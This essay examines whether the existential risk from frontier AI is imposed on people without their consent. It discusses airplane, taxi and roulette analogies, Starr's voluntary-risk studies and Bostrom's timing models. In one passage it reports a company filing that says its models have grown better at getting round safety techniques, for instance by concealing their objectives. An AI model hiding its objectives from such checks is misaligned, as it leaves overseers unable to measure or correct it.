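# Voluntary Risk and AI Risk Imposed Without Consent

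## The passenger who chooses to board and the public that is not asked

Almost everything people do puts someone else at some risk. A driver may hit a pedestrian, and a factory may poison a river. Philosophers call an act that raises the chance of harm to someone else a *risk imposition*, and they disagree about when it is permissible. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a new and very large example. A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable AI systems; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their leaders think the technology could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. They are building it anyway, and everyone bears the risk, whatever its size.

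*Prudence* is reasoning about what is good for oneself, as distinct from what one owes to others. *Consent*, in medicine and in most ordinary talk, means informed consent, which is permission that a person gives freely, understanding the risk and able to refuse. Philosophers also speak of hypothetical consent, the agreement that people would give, or could not reasonably withhold, under stated conditions. Collective consent comes from a group through a procedure such as a vote, and binds the members who disagree.

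### The prudence argument

The popular case for caution about AI appeals to prudence. In its best-known form, a March 2023 *New York Times* essay titled *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers whether they would board a plane if its own engineers warned of a 10% chance that it would crash and kill everyone on it. Technology companies, they wrote, are in a race "to put all of humanity on that plane." They wanted AI to move at whatever speed lets people get it right, not to stop permanently.

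Spelled out, the prudence argument runs roughly like this:

1. A sensible person refuses a serious chance of death for a modest gain.
2. Developing ever more capable AI at the present pace carries a serious chance of existential catastrophe.
3. What humanity gains by keeping that pace, compared with going more slowly, is modest beside what it could lose.
4. Humanity should treat a gamble with its survival as a sensible person treats a gamble with her life.
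5. So humanity should refuse the gamble.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Giansiracusa (2023) challenged the second within a day of the essay's publication, objecting that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and a great deal of data, while the AI estimates are "just made-up numbers." Enthusiasts dispute the third. Taylor (2023) reported in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, thought AI development should, if anything, speed up. Harari and colleagues' answer to people like Hoffman was that the benefits, however great, don't matter if the foundation under them gives way.

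The fourth premise gets the least attention, though it extends the argument from one person to the whole species. The plane comparison hides this step. "Would you still board?" is a question for a passenger who can refuse, but in a race to put all of humanity on the plane, other people decide for her. When Raskin tried the comparison on the NBC presenter Lester Holt, in a March 2023 interview transcribed in *Video Link*, Holt replied, "Leave me at the gate!" and Raskin agreed. But nobody can stay at the gate in the case of AI. A person who never uses a chatbot, and who would refuse any odds the developers offered, runs the same risk of extinction as the developers do.

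Later versions of the airplane analogy also give passengers a choice that the public does not have with AI. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a hypothetical Boeing head of safety announces before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not know how to make it safe. The passengers who hear this could presumably get off.

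### The taxi and the bridge

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), by the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström, opens with a comparison that raises the question of permission. You are in the back of a taxi with your two closest family members, and the canal bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, turns round and asks, "Shall we try and jump it?" You work out that the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% probability of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so of course you say no.

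For a passenger with forty years left to live, a 1% chance of death means an expected loss of about 146 days of life, while the jump gains her only five minutes. If she values all her minutes equally, the risk would have to fall to around one in four million for the gain to match the expected loss.

Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, deciding in August 2025 whether to release GPT-5. In both cases someone weighs a pleasant and likely outcome against a terrible and less likely one, and the possible loss is far greater than the hoped-for gain. Häggström lists three differences. The taxi passengers know the probability of a crash, whereas no reliable estimate exists for a new AI model. The potential benefit and the potential harm are both vastly larger with AI, since GPT-5 might do a great deal of good but might also endanger eight billion lives. And the taxi driver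 asks the passengers, whereas Altman has asked "very few or perhaps none" of the people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström thinks all three differences make Altman's obligation to hold back even greater than the driver's.

The difference in stakes supports that conclusion less clearly than Häggström suggests. There are four people in the taxi and eight billion on the planet, so the loss is two billion times larger. If the gain grew by the same factor, it would come to five minutes for every person alive, and a very useful product might well beat that. The AI gamble could therefore be a better bet per person than the jump. It could still be a bad one, because at a 1% risk the gain would have to be worth something like five months of life to each person. The answer depends on how much good one expects from the technology, not only on the number of lives at stake.

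Not knowing the odds also supports restraint less clearly than it first seems to, because an unknown probability might be lower than 1% as easily as higher. Häggström argues for restraint by placing the burden of proof on developers. He says they should show convincingly, before they deploy a model, that the risk is small, and he thinks they have failed to. That demand is reasonable for people who endanger others but would be odd for someone who endangers only herself, so the argument from uncertainty already depends on the risk falling on other people.

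The remaining objection is the lack of permission, which doesn't depend on the odds or the size of the prize. If the taxi driver had jumped the bridge without asking his passengers and landed safely, they would still have had reason to complain. Humanity has survived OpenAI's release of GPT-5 and several successors, but that doesn't show the releases were free of risk, since 99 in 100 of the taxi driver's jumps would also end well.

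### Russian roulette with other people's heads

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the field's most prominent voices on safety, has changed the image he uses for AI risk. In September 2023, Taylor reported, he asked a London audience whether they would like to get on a plane that nobody had tested. In February 2026, he used Russian roulette instead, telling the news agency AFP at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that for governments to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" is "a total dereliction of duty" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). Players of Russian roulette ordinarily risk only their own lives, but in Russell's version a few players risk everyone's.

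Russell aimed the charge at governments because he believes that each of the heads of the main AI companies "wants to disarm" but cannot do so alone, since investors would fire them. Some had said so in public and some had told him privately, according to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. Outsiders cannot check the private statements. If Russell is right, though, it is not quite accurate to say that a few people are freely choosing for everyone, since each chooses under pressure from the others and only a state could release them from it. Häggström grants that this pressure, the thought that if we don't do it someone else will, explains a good deal of the companies' behaviour, but he denies that it excuses any of that behaviour.

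### Three questions in one

A reader can quickly say "no" to the plane, the taxi and the revolver without noticing that the "no" could answer any of three questions. Is the gamble wise for me? Is it wise for humanity? May someone else take it on my behalf?

Whether the risk is wise for a particular person depends partly on their circumstances. A healthy young parent has a lot to lose, while someone dying of a disease that faster research might cure has much less to lose and perhaps everything to gain. It also depends on taste. In July 2025 Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly, since he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen" (quoted in Axios' *Amodei on AI*, 2025). There is little to dispute in this as a statement of what Musk wants from his own life, but it gives nobody else a reason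 to run the risk.

Judging whether a risk is wise for humanity requires adding up gains and losses across people, and how to do that is contentious. Häggström gives the example of a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. In expectation it kills 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on." Counting future generations makes the figure far larger. Yet he declines to rest his case on such sums, because decision theorists have never agreed on how to handle tiny probabilities of huge losses. He has also come to regard discussing future generations as an impractical detour when people now alive are in danger.

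Another approach is to set a maximum acceptable risk. In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept for the sake of continued AI development, and he put his own at 2%. He reasoned that humanity faces many other extinction threats and that advanced AI might save it from some of them. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each release separately, because if every new model carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of survival would drop below one half at the 35th release.

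Whether a person would accept a risk is a separate question from whether someone else may take it on their behalf. Aaronson treats his parameter, the highest risk he would accept, as an individual judgement. Suppose his neighbour's limit is one in ten thousand. A developer who goes ahead at a risk of 1% stays within Aaronson's limit but overrides his neighbour's. Further information about AI would not remove that conflict, because the two might agree on every fact.

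The answer to the first question, whether yes or no, does not settle the third. An operation may be in a patient's interest, and a surgeon may still wrong her by performing it without permission. Conversely, a town council that moves heavy lorries away from a school and onto a quiet street makes life more dangerous for the people who live there. They would be imprudent to volunteer for this, but the council may have every right to do it.

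Häggström's one historical precedent also belongs under the third question. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but the 1946 report on the problem still ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The people in charge turned out to be right about the physics, but they did not know that for certain when they went ahead with the test, and the rest of the world could not have objected because the project was secret.

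### Who decides now, and what they think the odds are

As of early October 2026, the US Congress had passed no law on AI, according to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Executives from the leading AI companies had just signed an agreement at the White House to establish voluntary standards. A California law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and plans for catastrophic risks, and to report any loss of control over a model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed going further by creating a regulator, modeled on the US aviation authority, that could block or reverse a release.

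The companies therefore still largely control the pace of development. In September 2026 both Amodei and Altman said that it should be slower (ABC7 Los Angeles, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). But the limits Amodei proposed depend on the whole industry moving together, as Umoh pointed out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, objected to private companies making a decision of this kind alone, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause had made the same complaint about "unelected tech leaders".

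Two heads of frontier companies have put the risk at 10% or more:

- **Dario Amodei** gave a range of 10 to 25% in a 2023 interview that Häggström cites. In September 2025, when an Axios interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", the industry's slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, he said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going really well.
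- **Elon Musk** has hovered between 10 and 20%, by the account that Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, gave in September 2026.

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In September 2026, he wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at above 10%. He added that the company does not yet have a plan for solving the problem for superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him and a colleague, Samuel Marks, who said that more senior employees are generally more worried.

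Such figures are not very reliable as measurements. Some people mean literal extinction by "doom" and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes, so the percentages do not all refer to the same event. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that the figures have no data behind them and lend authority to a wild claim. Critics also suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their own valuations. These objections seriously weaken the second premise of the prudence argument, which requires the risk to be serious in fact. They do less to weaken the complaint about permission. Someone who sincerely believes that his work has a one-in-ten chance of killing his neighbours, and who carries on without asking them, has made a decision about their lives based on that belief,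 even if he had no basis for the number.

Asked in September 2026 about a 10% chance of extinction, Altman said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, and he called even that level of risk "unacceptable", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). Three weeks later he told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of the benefits. He thinks people should accept bounded risks, which they understand, and refuse catastrophic ones. He also warned that shutting people out of the technology in the name of safety would take away their say over the future. This is a fair point, because whoever restricts the technology is also choosing for everyone else. Applying his distinction depends heavily on judging whether a particular model's risk is bounded or catastrophic,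 and OpenAI still largely makes that judgement for its own models.

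## What makes a risk voluntary, and how much it matters to people

A plane passenger more or less chooses the risk of a crash, while someone whose house lies under the flight path does not. But choosing a risk involves several things, and some can be present without the others. The passenger knows that planes occasionally crash, or could easily find out. She has alternatives she could live with, such as the train or a holiday nearer home. She can leave until the doors close, and the flight takes her somewhere she wants to go. Yet once she is in her seat, she has almost no control over the risk, because she can do nothing about the weather, the engines or the pilot's state of mind.

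A plane crash can kill a man in his house near the airport, even if he never chose to fly and gets no benefit from the airport. But if he knew about the runway when he bought the house, paid a fifth less than a similar house elsewhere would have cost, and could have afforded the other house, he took on the risk about as voluntarily as a passenger does. His neighbour had lived in the street for thirty years when the airport opened the runway. She can leave only by giving up her home and selling it at a loss, so her staying is poor evidence that she accepts the risk. A saleswoman who will lose her job if she refuses to fly is more like this neighbour than like a passenger going on holiday.

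Some of these conditions are more important than others. Control isn't necessary, since a novice climber who hires a guide voluntarily trusts him with her life. Nor does a volunteer have to benefit, as when someone gives a kidney to a stranger. People can also benefit from risks they never chose, as babies do from vaccination. Who benefits has more to do with whether a risk is fair than with whether it is voluntary. But knowledge and a tolerable alternative seem indispensable. Nobody can accept a risk she has never heard of, and a person who accepts one because every other option is dreadful has little choice. Being able to leave later is important for risks that last, because people learn things and change their minds.

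Risks shared by a whole society usually do badly on these tests. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts the danger from a liquefied natural gas facility, which tends to fall on people whether they like it or not, with that from eating saturated fat, which is more a matter of individual choice. The risk of extinction from AI is like the risk from the gas facility, but it extends to everyone, wherever they live.

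### Who runs the risk from AI

People who work for an AI company, buy its shares or use its chatbot take on ordinary risks, such as losing money or getting bad advice. They can avoid those risks by staying away from the company, but that would not protect them from an existential catastrophe.

The developers' own staff come closest to the passenger. They know as much about the danger as anyone does, they are very well paid, most of them could find good jobs elsewhere, and some have a say in how carefully their employer proceeds. They can stop helping to create the risk by resigning, but they will still be exposed to it like everyone else. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, but if Anthropic or one of its rivals builds something that kills everyone, former employees will die too, so Coxon's chance of dying that way is practically the same as it was the day before the resignation.

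Investors have received the most formal warning. In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus that American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that 93 of its 335 pages cover risks to the investment. Alongside the usual worries about competitors and regulators, the company warns that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company acknowledges that people inside Anthropic share this concern, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. The company also says that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques,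 for instance by concealing their objectives, which may make it harder to measure how well aligned they are. It also admits, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures.

It is debatable whether this is enough for informed consent. Mills calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of stock market listings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the filing section by section, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, and only in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot" (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Both can be right, because the risk section runs to nearly 70,000 words, more than four times as many as Meta's did, and a few sentences about the end of humanity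 can be unprecedented and still be easy to miss. The words "could pose" also give readers little idea of how high the chief executive has put the chance.

The larger difficulty is that an investor's consent covers only the risk to her money. A market strategist told Ortutay that the point of disclosure is to set out the risks "so that people understand if they want to participate". Someone who reads all 93 pages and decides not to participate has protected her savings, but she still faces the risk of extinction described in the same document. Securities law gives her a careful procedure for accepting or refusing the financial risk, and nobody has built a comparable procedure for the risk of extinction.

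Shareholders don't get much control either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. A trust with no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". That group has no vote, and if the warnings are sincere, it includes everyone alive.

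Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for members of the public who wanted to buy shares directly, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, and these buyers at least made a choice. Others will come to own a small part of the company without deciding to, through index funds and workplace pensions (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*). One of the largest funds that track the S&P 500 cannot hold the shares before late 2027, according to FitzGerald (2026), in *Anthropic Just Went Public at $1.5 Trillion*. A saver in such a fund may not know that she has money in a company that warns about human extinction, though she can usually switch to another fund if she finds out.

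By nearly every test, the risk from AI is less voluntary for people who have never used a chatbot than the risk from planes is for the neighbour under the flight path. Many don't know that some AI developers think extinction is a realistic possibility. Those who do know can't escape the risk by moving, as the neighbour could by selling his house. They may well benefit from AI, since a drug it helps to discover can cure people who have never used AI. But benefiting in this way doesn't make the risk voluntary.

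Children can give informed consent to very little, so parents ordinarily decide for them, on the understanding that they decide for the child's good. A mother who has her son vaccinated exposes him to a small risk that he has not agreed to, and few people think she wrongs him. But AI developers have not asked her about the risks of AI, so her authority over her son cannot stand in for his consent. Children also have the most at stake, since they have the most years to lose in a catastrophe and the most to enjoy any benefits of the technology.

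### Whether using the products is consent

More than a billion people use AI products, most of them by choice, and many pay to do so. Choosing to use these products does not by itself mean that they have accepted the risks of AI.

Chatbot users have accepted some risks. A student who lets a chatbot write her essay accepts that it may get the facts wrong and that her teacher may find out. She knows about both risks and could avoid them by writing the essay herself. To agree to an existential risk, she would have to know about it, but opening an account involves no warning like the one Anthropic gave its investors. She would also have to understand that her agreement covered future models far more capable than the one she uses for homework.

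Even a perfectly informed user cannot escape the risk of an AI catastrophe by refusing to use AI. If she deletes her account, she loses a useful tool and faces the same risk of extinction. Her position is like that of a patient whose surgeon hands her a consent form but intends to operate whether or not she signs it. The patient's signature might show that she was willing, but the surgeon could not say afterwards that he had operated because she let him.

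Users' subscriptions help pay for the next model, so a defender of the companies could argue that users help to produce the risk and have little reason to complain about it. This is partly right, because development would probably slow down if a hundred million subscribers left at once. But one subscriber's departure has almost no effect, and she cannot make the others leave with her. Drivers who pay for petrol help to pollute the air, and this doesn't normally stop them from objecting to the level of pollution that their government allows. Many users, like the saleswoman, also have an employer who expects them to use the tools.

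The billion users do show that people find the products worth having. This is evidence against the third premise of the prudence argument, that the gains from the present pace are modest, but it is weaker than it looks, because a person can want today's chatbot without wanting its successors to arrive as fast as possible. Even if every user had knowingly accepted the risk, they would have accepted it only for themselves, and about seven billion other people would still face it without having agreed to it.

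### A factor of a thousand

People care whether they have chosen a risk. The best-known estimate of how much they care comes from Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, who concluded in 1969 that the public will accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

Starr inferred the number from the risks people already tolerated, rather than by asking them. He assumed, as Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe it in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, that a society gradually arrives, by trial and error, at an "essentially optimum" balance of risks and benefits. For each of several activities, he used accident records to estimate the risk of death, and he estimated the benefit in dollars per person. He then divided the activities into voluntary and involuntary ones and plotted risk against benefit. In both groups, the risk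 seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit carried about eight times the risk. But for the same benefit, people ran a risk about a thousand times greater when they had chosen the activity.

Starr hedged the result, but others soon quoted it as though it were a law of human behaviour. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, checked whether his data supported it. The involuntary curve was based on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so he had placed that point arbitrarily. When Otway and Cohen left it out and fitted a curve to the other three, involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit instead of the cube. Voluntary risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8.

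These curves differ too much for a single ratio to hold. Each time the benefit doubles, the ratio of accepted voluntary risk to accepted imposed risk shrinks by a factor of about eighteen, and beyond the point where the curves cross, people would appear to accept more risk when it is imposed on them. Otway and Cohen did not believe this result. They argued that three or four observations can produce almost any curve, and they called any numerical ratio drawn from Starr's data speculative.

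The estimates of benefit were shaky too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much smaller the economy might be without it. Otway and Cohen noted that the total output of the electricity, gas and sanitation industries was only about $100 per person. They did not claim that the smaller number was correct. But under Starr's own cube rule, a tenfold change in the benefit changes the tolerable risk by a factor of 1,000. If electric power was on his involuntary curve at $1,000, valuing it at $100 would put it on the voluntary one, and the effect would disappear for that case.

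Starr's classification of risks is also open to question. According to Otway and Cohen, it counts commercial aviation as involuntary, yet the popular argument about AI uses the airline passenger as an example of free choice. It is also odd to say that people "accept" an involuntary risk. If someone living under a flight path has not sold her house, a method like Starr's would record that as acceptance. For risks that nobody chose, his figures measure what people have endured, which may be much more than they would have agreed to.

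Otway and Cohen nevertheless thought that having some control over the outcome and being able to avoid exposure are important to whether people accept a risk. They doubted only that anyone could estimate the size of the effect from accident statistics.

### Asking people instead

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked people directly about thirty activities and technologies, from swimming and home appliances to handguns, surgery and nuclear power. The 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and members' husbands. Some scored the risks and others the benefits. All of them then said how much safer each item would have to be to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could become and still be acceptable. Finally, they rated every item on nine seven-point scales, including how voluntary the risk was, how well people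 understood it, how much control they had over it, whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers, and how much they dreaded it.

In about half of their judgements, participants said an activity should be safer, which counts against Starr's assumption that society has already found the right balance. They agreed with him that greater benefits justify greater risks, although the correlation was modest (0.42 among those who had scored risks and 0.31 among those who had scored benefits). Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of almost every scale. *Rating the Risks*, which covers the League and three other groups, reports that people saw its risks as involuntary, unknown, uncontrollable, catastrophic and dreadful.

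The effect of choice is hard to isolate because voluntariness tends to occur with other qualities. Participants in *Rating the Risks* typically judged voluntary risks to be well known and controllable, so a person who seems to prefer voluntary risks may instead prefer familiar or controllable ones. Slovic and colleagues concluded that familiarity, control, catastrophic potential, fairness and knowledge all seem to influence what people will accept, whereas Starr had singled out voluntariness. Dread was the strongest predictor of how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, with more dread predicting higher perceived risk and a desire for stricter regulation.

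Much of the apparent aversion to imposed risk in Starr's result might therefore be a horror of catastrophe. Skiing kills people one at a time, while air crashes and natural disasters kill many at once, so comparing them mixes the effect of choice with the effect of the accident's size. This explanation is plausible, but correlations across thirty hazards cannot establish it, because they don't show how people's reactions would change if only the element of choice changed.

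Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study almost unchanged. In August 2013 they recruited participants from across the United States through an online labour market, and kept 75 after removing those who had not read the instructions. The order in which people ranked the thirty risks had barely moved since the 1970s (a rank correlation of 0.83). People now saw the risks as slightly more voluntary on average. Five of the items show how the ratings relate to one another:

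| Hazard | Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | Kills singly (1) or in large numbers (7) | Common (1) to dreaded (7) | Perceived risk | How many times safer it should be* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 1.57 | 2.50 | 2.24 | 29 | 12.1 / 7.1 |
| Smoking | 1.66 | 2.36 | 2.69 | 56 | 1.0 / 1.3 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.88 | 6.00 | 4.49 | 34 | 0.7 / 0.8 |
| Pesticides | 4.57 | 3.81 | 3.67 | 31 | 0.7 / 1.1 |
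| Nuclear power | 5.08 | 5.97 | 5.28 | 64 | 2.5 / 2.7 |

*The figures are average answers from the people who had scored risks and from those who had scored benefits. A figure below 1 means that the risk could be higher.

Participants rated commercial aviation and nuclear power as equally prone to kill many people at once, almost equally likely to be fatal when something goes wrong, and hard for the individual to control. They also gave the two similar scores for benefit, 51 and 58. But they put flying on the voluntary side of the scale and nuclear power at the involuntary extreme, and they would have let flying become somewhat riskier while wanting nuclear power to be about two and a half times safer. We would expect this if choice had an effect of its own, though a much smaller one than Starr estimated. People also dreaded nuclear power more and thought it newer, so even this close comparison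 doesn't isolate the effect of choice.

The other hazards on the list fit the pattern less well. Skiing was the most voluntary risk of all, yet people wanted it to be between seven and twelve times safer, while they were fairly content with pesticides, the second least voluntary. Across all thirty hazards, the correlation between how voluntary people thought a risk was and how much safer they wanted it to be is about zero. This is weak evidence, because the averages come from a few dozen people doing a difficult task for three dollars, and it is strange that they would worry more about the safety standards of skiing than of smoking. But the figures don't support a large, general discount for voluntary risks.

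Fox-Glassman and Weber also found that dread had become more influential since 1978, and that the underlying factor they labelled dread now depended more heavily on whether a risk was involuntary and uncontrollable. If being unable to refuse a risk is part of what makes it dreadful, then dread may be one of the ways choice has its effect, and it does not explain that effect away.

AI was not among the thirty hazards, and it would fit badly on the scale. Participants were told to choose a number near the middle if they thought an activity's risks were partly voluntary and partly not. A single rating for AI would therefore combine the risk to a student who might get a bad mark by using AI with the risk to a farmer who has never seen a chatbot and might die in a catastrophe, and a score of 4 would be wrong for both. Researchers who want to know what people think of the imposed risk have to ask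 about it separately.

### From an attitude to a reason

Suppose Starr had been right, and that Scott Aaronson's 2% is his limit for a risk of extinction he takes on voluntarily. His limit for a risk that somebody else imposes, with the same benefit to him, would then be a thousandth of that, which is 0.002%, or one in 50,000. If he got only half the benefit, the cube rule would cut the limit by another factor of eight.

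This arithmetic makes no difference to anyone who believes even the lowest of Amodei's figures, 10%, because that exceeds Aaronson's limit even before the limit is divided. It does matter to someone who shares Aaronson's limit and puts the risk at half a percent. Even if the right factor were only 10, she could accept the gamble as a volunteer and object to it as a bystander. But the calculation extrapolates Starr's curves a very long way, from accidents that kill some people to one that kills everyone.

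Even a reliable factor would only describe how people feel, and people can be at ease with terrible things. In the 2013 survey, handguns scored highest for perceived risk, at 77, and participants on average considered that level acceptable. Victims of shootings can still have a legitimate complaint. People can also fear things that do them no harm. Residents may dread a hostel for psychiatric patients far more than the busy road outside it, but their dread does not give them a right to keep the patients out.

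Attitudes do carry some moral weight. Fear is unpleasant, so a developer who frightens millions of people does them some harm even if the danger is imaginary. A widespread reaction can also be a sign that people have noticed a real problem. Otway, who had criticised Starr, and a co-author later argued that public disputes about risk are often about something other than risk. According to Slovic and colleagues, Otway thought they were about whether the decision-making institutions were legitimate, and about who got the hazards and who got the benefits. If so, a resident who tells an interviewer that a power station is too dangerous may mean that nobody had the right to put it there without asking her.

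Her complaint may be justified, but a survey can't show that it is, just as a poll in favour of AI regulation can't by itself show what governments owe their citizens. She needs a reason that would hold even if most of her neighbours didn't mind the risk. The reason might be that the decision was partly hers to make, or that the builders took the profit and left her with the danger. These reasons don't depend on anyone feeling dread. Parents could raise the same objections on behalf of a six-year-old who has no opinion about the risk from AI.

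## Whether the prudence argument survives the missing choice

If the prudence argument worked, nobody would need to settle who may decide for whom, because developing AI at the present pace would be a bad gamble for everybody. Even a developer who thought only of himself would refuse it.

The most detailed attempt to show that it might be a good gamble is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work persuaded many people to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. The paper asks when people now alive should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom disputes the third premise of the prudence argument, that the gain is modest. He does not dispute the first, that a sensible person refuses a serious chance of death for a modest gain, and he grants for the sake of argument that the risk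 is very high, which is more than the second premise requires.

### Surgery instead of roulette

Bostrom thinks comparing AI to Russian roulette is misleading, because a player who puts the revolver down can expect to go on living. He prefers the comparison to a patient with severe heart disease, who has perhaps several months to live without a bypass operation. The operation might kill her, but if it works she gains many years in better health, and many sensible patients consent to it. He argues that everyone alive is in something like her position. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a radical advance in medicine everyone else now alive will die within decades. Superintelligence could supply that advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone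 dies if nobody builds it.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. The average person now alive has about 40 years left. Suppose that success would lower everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and keep it there. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007). Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, so it beats never launching when

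(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure shocked people, but it has little bearing on the third premise, which compares the present pace with a slower one. Knowing that an operation today is better than none does little to help a heart patient decide whether to have it now or wait two years for a much better surgeon. Bostrom makes this point himself, and most of his paper is about how long to wait.

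### How long to wait

In his basic timing model, safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year, while about 2.5% of people die each year from ordinary causes. It pays to wait as long as another year of research saves more expected life than the year's deaths cost. In symbols, let m₀ be the yearly death rate before a successful launch, m₁ the rate after it, and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. The best moment to launch comes when the remaining risk has fallen to

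(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, this is nearly 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but roughly two in a hundred people who would have survived an immediate launch would die during that year. If research halved the risk every year, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk fell to about 3%.

If research cut the risk by 10% a year, someone who put the risk of an immediate launch at 10%, the low end of Dario Amodei's range, should go ahead at once, while someone who put it at 25%, the high end, should wait nearly three years. If the risk halved every year, the first person should wait about a year and a half, and the second should still wait nearly three years.

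Bostrom then adds refinements one at a time. He discounts future years by 3% annually, since people often care less about the distant future. He supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good. Finally, he accounts for most people valuing an extra decade more when they have thirty years left than when they have a thousand. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

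| Assumption added | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (life expectancy only) | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after success twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years |
| Extra years worth less and less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

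*The delays come from the tables in the forum version of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for research that cuts the risk by 10% a year. The limits below 97% follow from his formulas and parameters.*

Discounting alone more than halves the limit, because most of the 1,400 years lie centuries away. The most notorious result is that, in the basic model, launching immediately is better even at a 95% risk if research makes no progress. With a 3% discount rate as the only change, never launching is better in that case if the risk is above 44%.

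The allowance for caution is rather small. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. But with the value he takes from health economics, and leaving discounting aside, a person would accept the flip if winning multiplied her remaining life by a little over two and a half. She would risk forty remaining years for an even chance of 102. Some people might do so, but it is hard to believe that most would.

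The later models divide the wait into the time before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human-level abilities across the board, and the time between building it and deploying it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system. He assumes they would cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the year after that. If AGI existed today and carried a 20% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years. If it were five years away and someone could bring it forward, people now alive would do best to have it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

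He also tries a version in which developers don't know the risk, which could be anything from 1 to 99%, and run imperfect safety tests before deciding whether to launch. Under the best policy, they would launch at an average risk of 4 to 21%, depending on the scenario. Even a careful decision-maker in this model would expose everyone to a far higher risk of death than airline passengers would accept.

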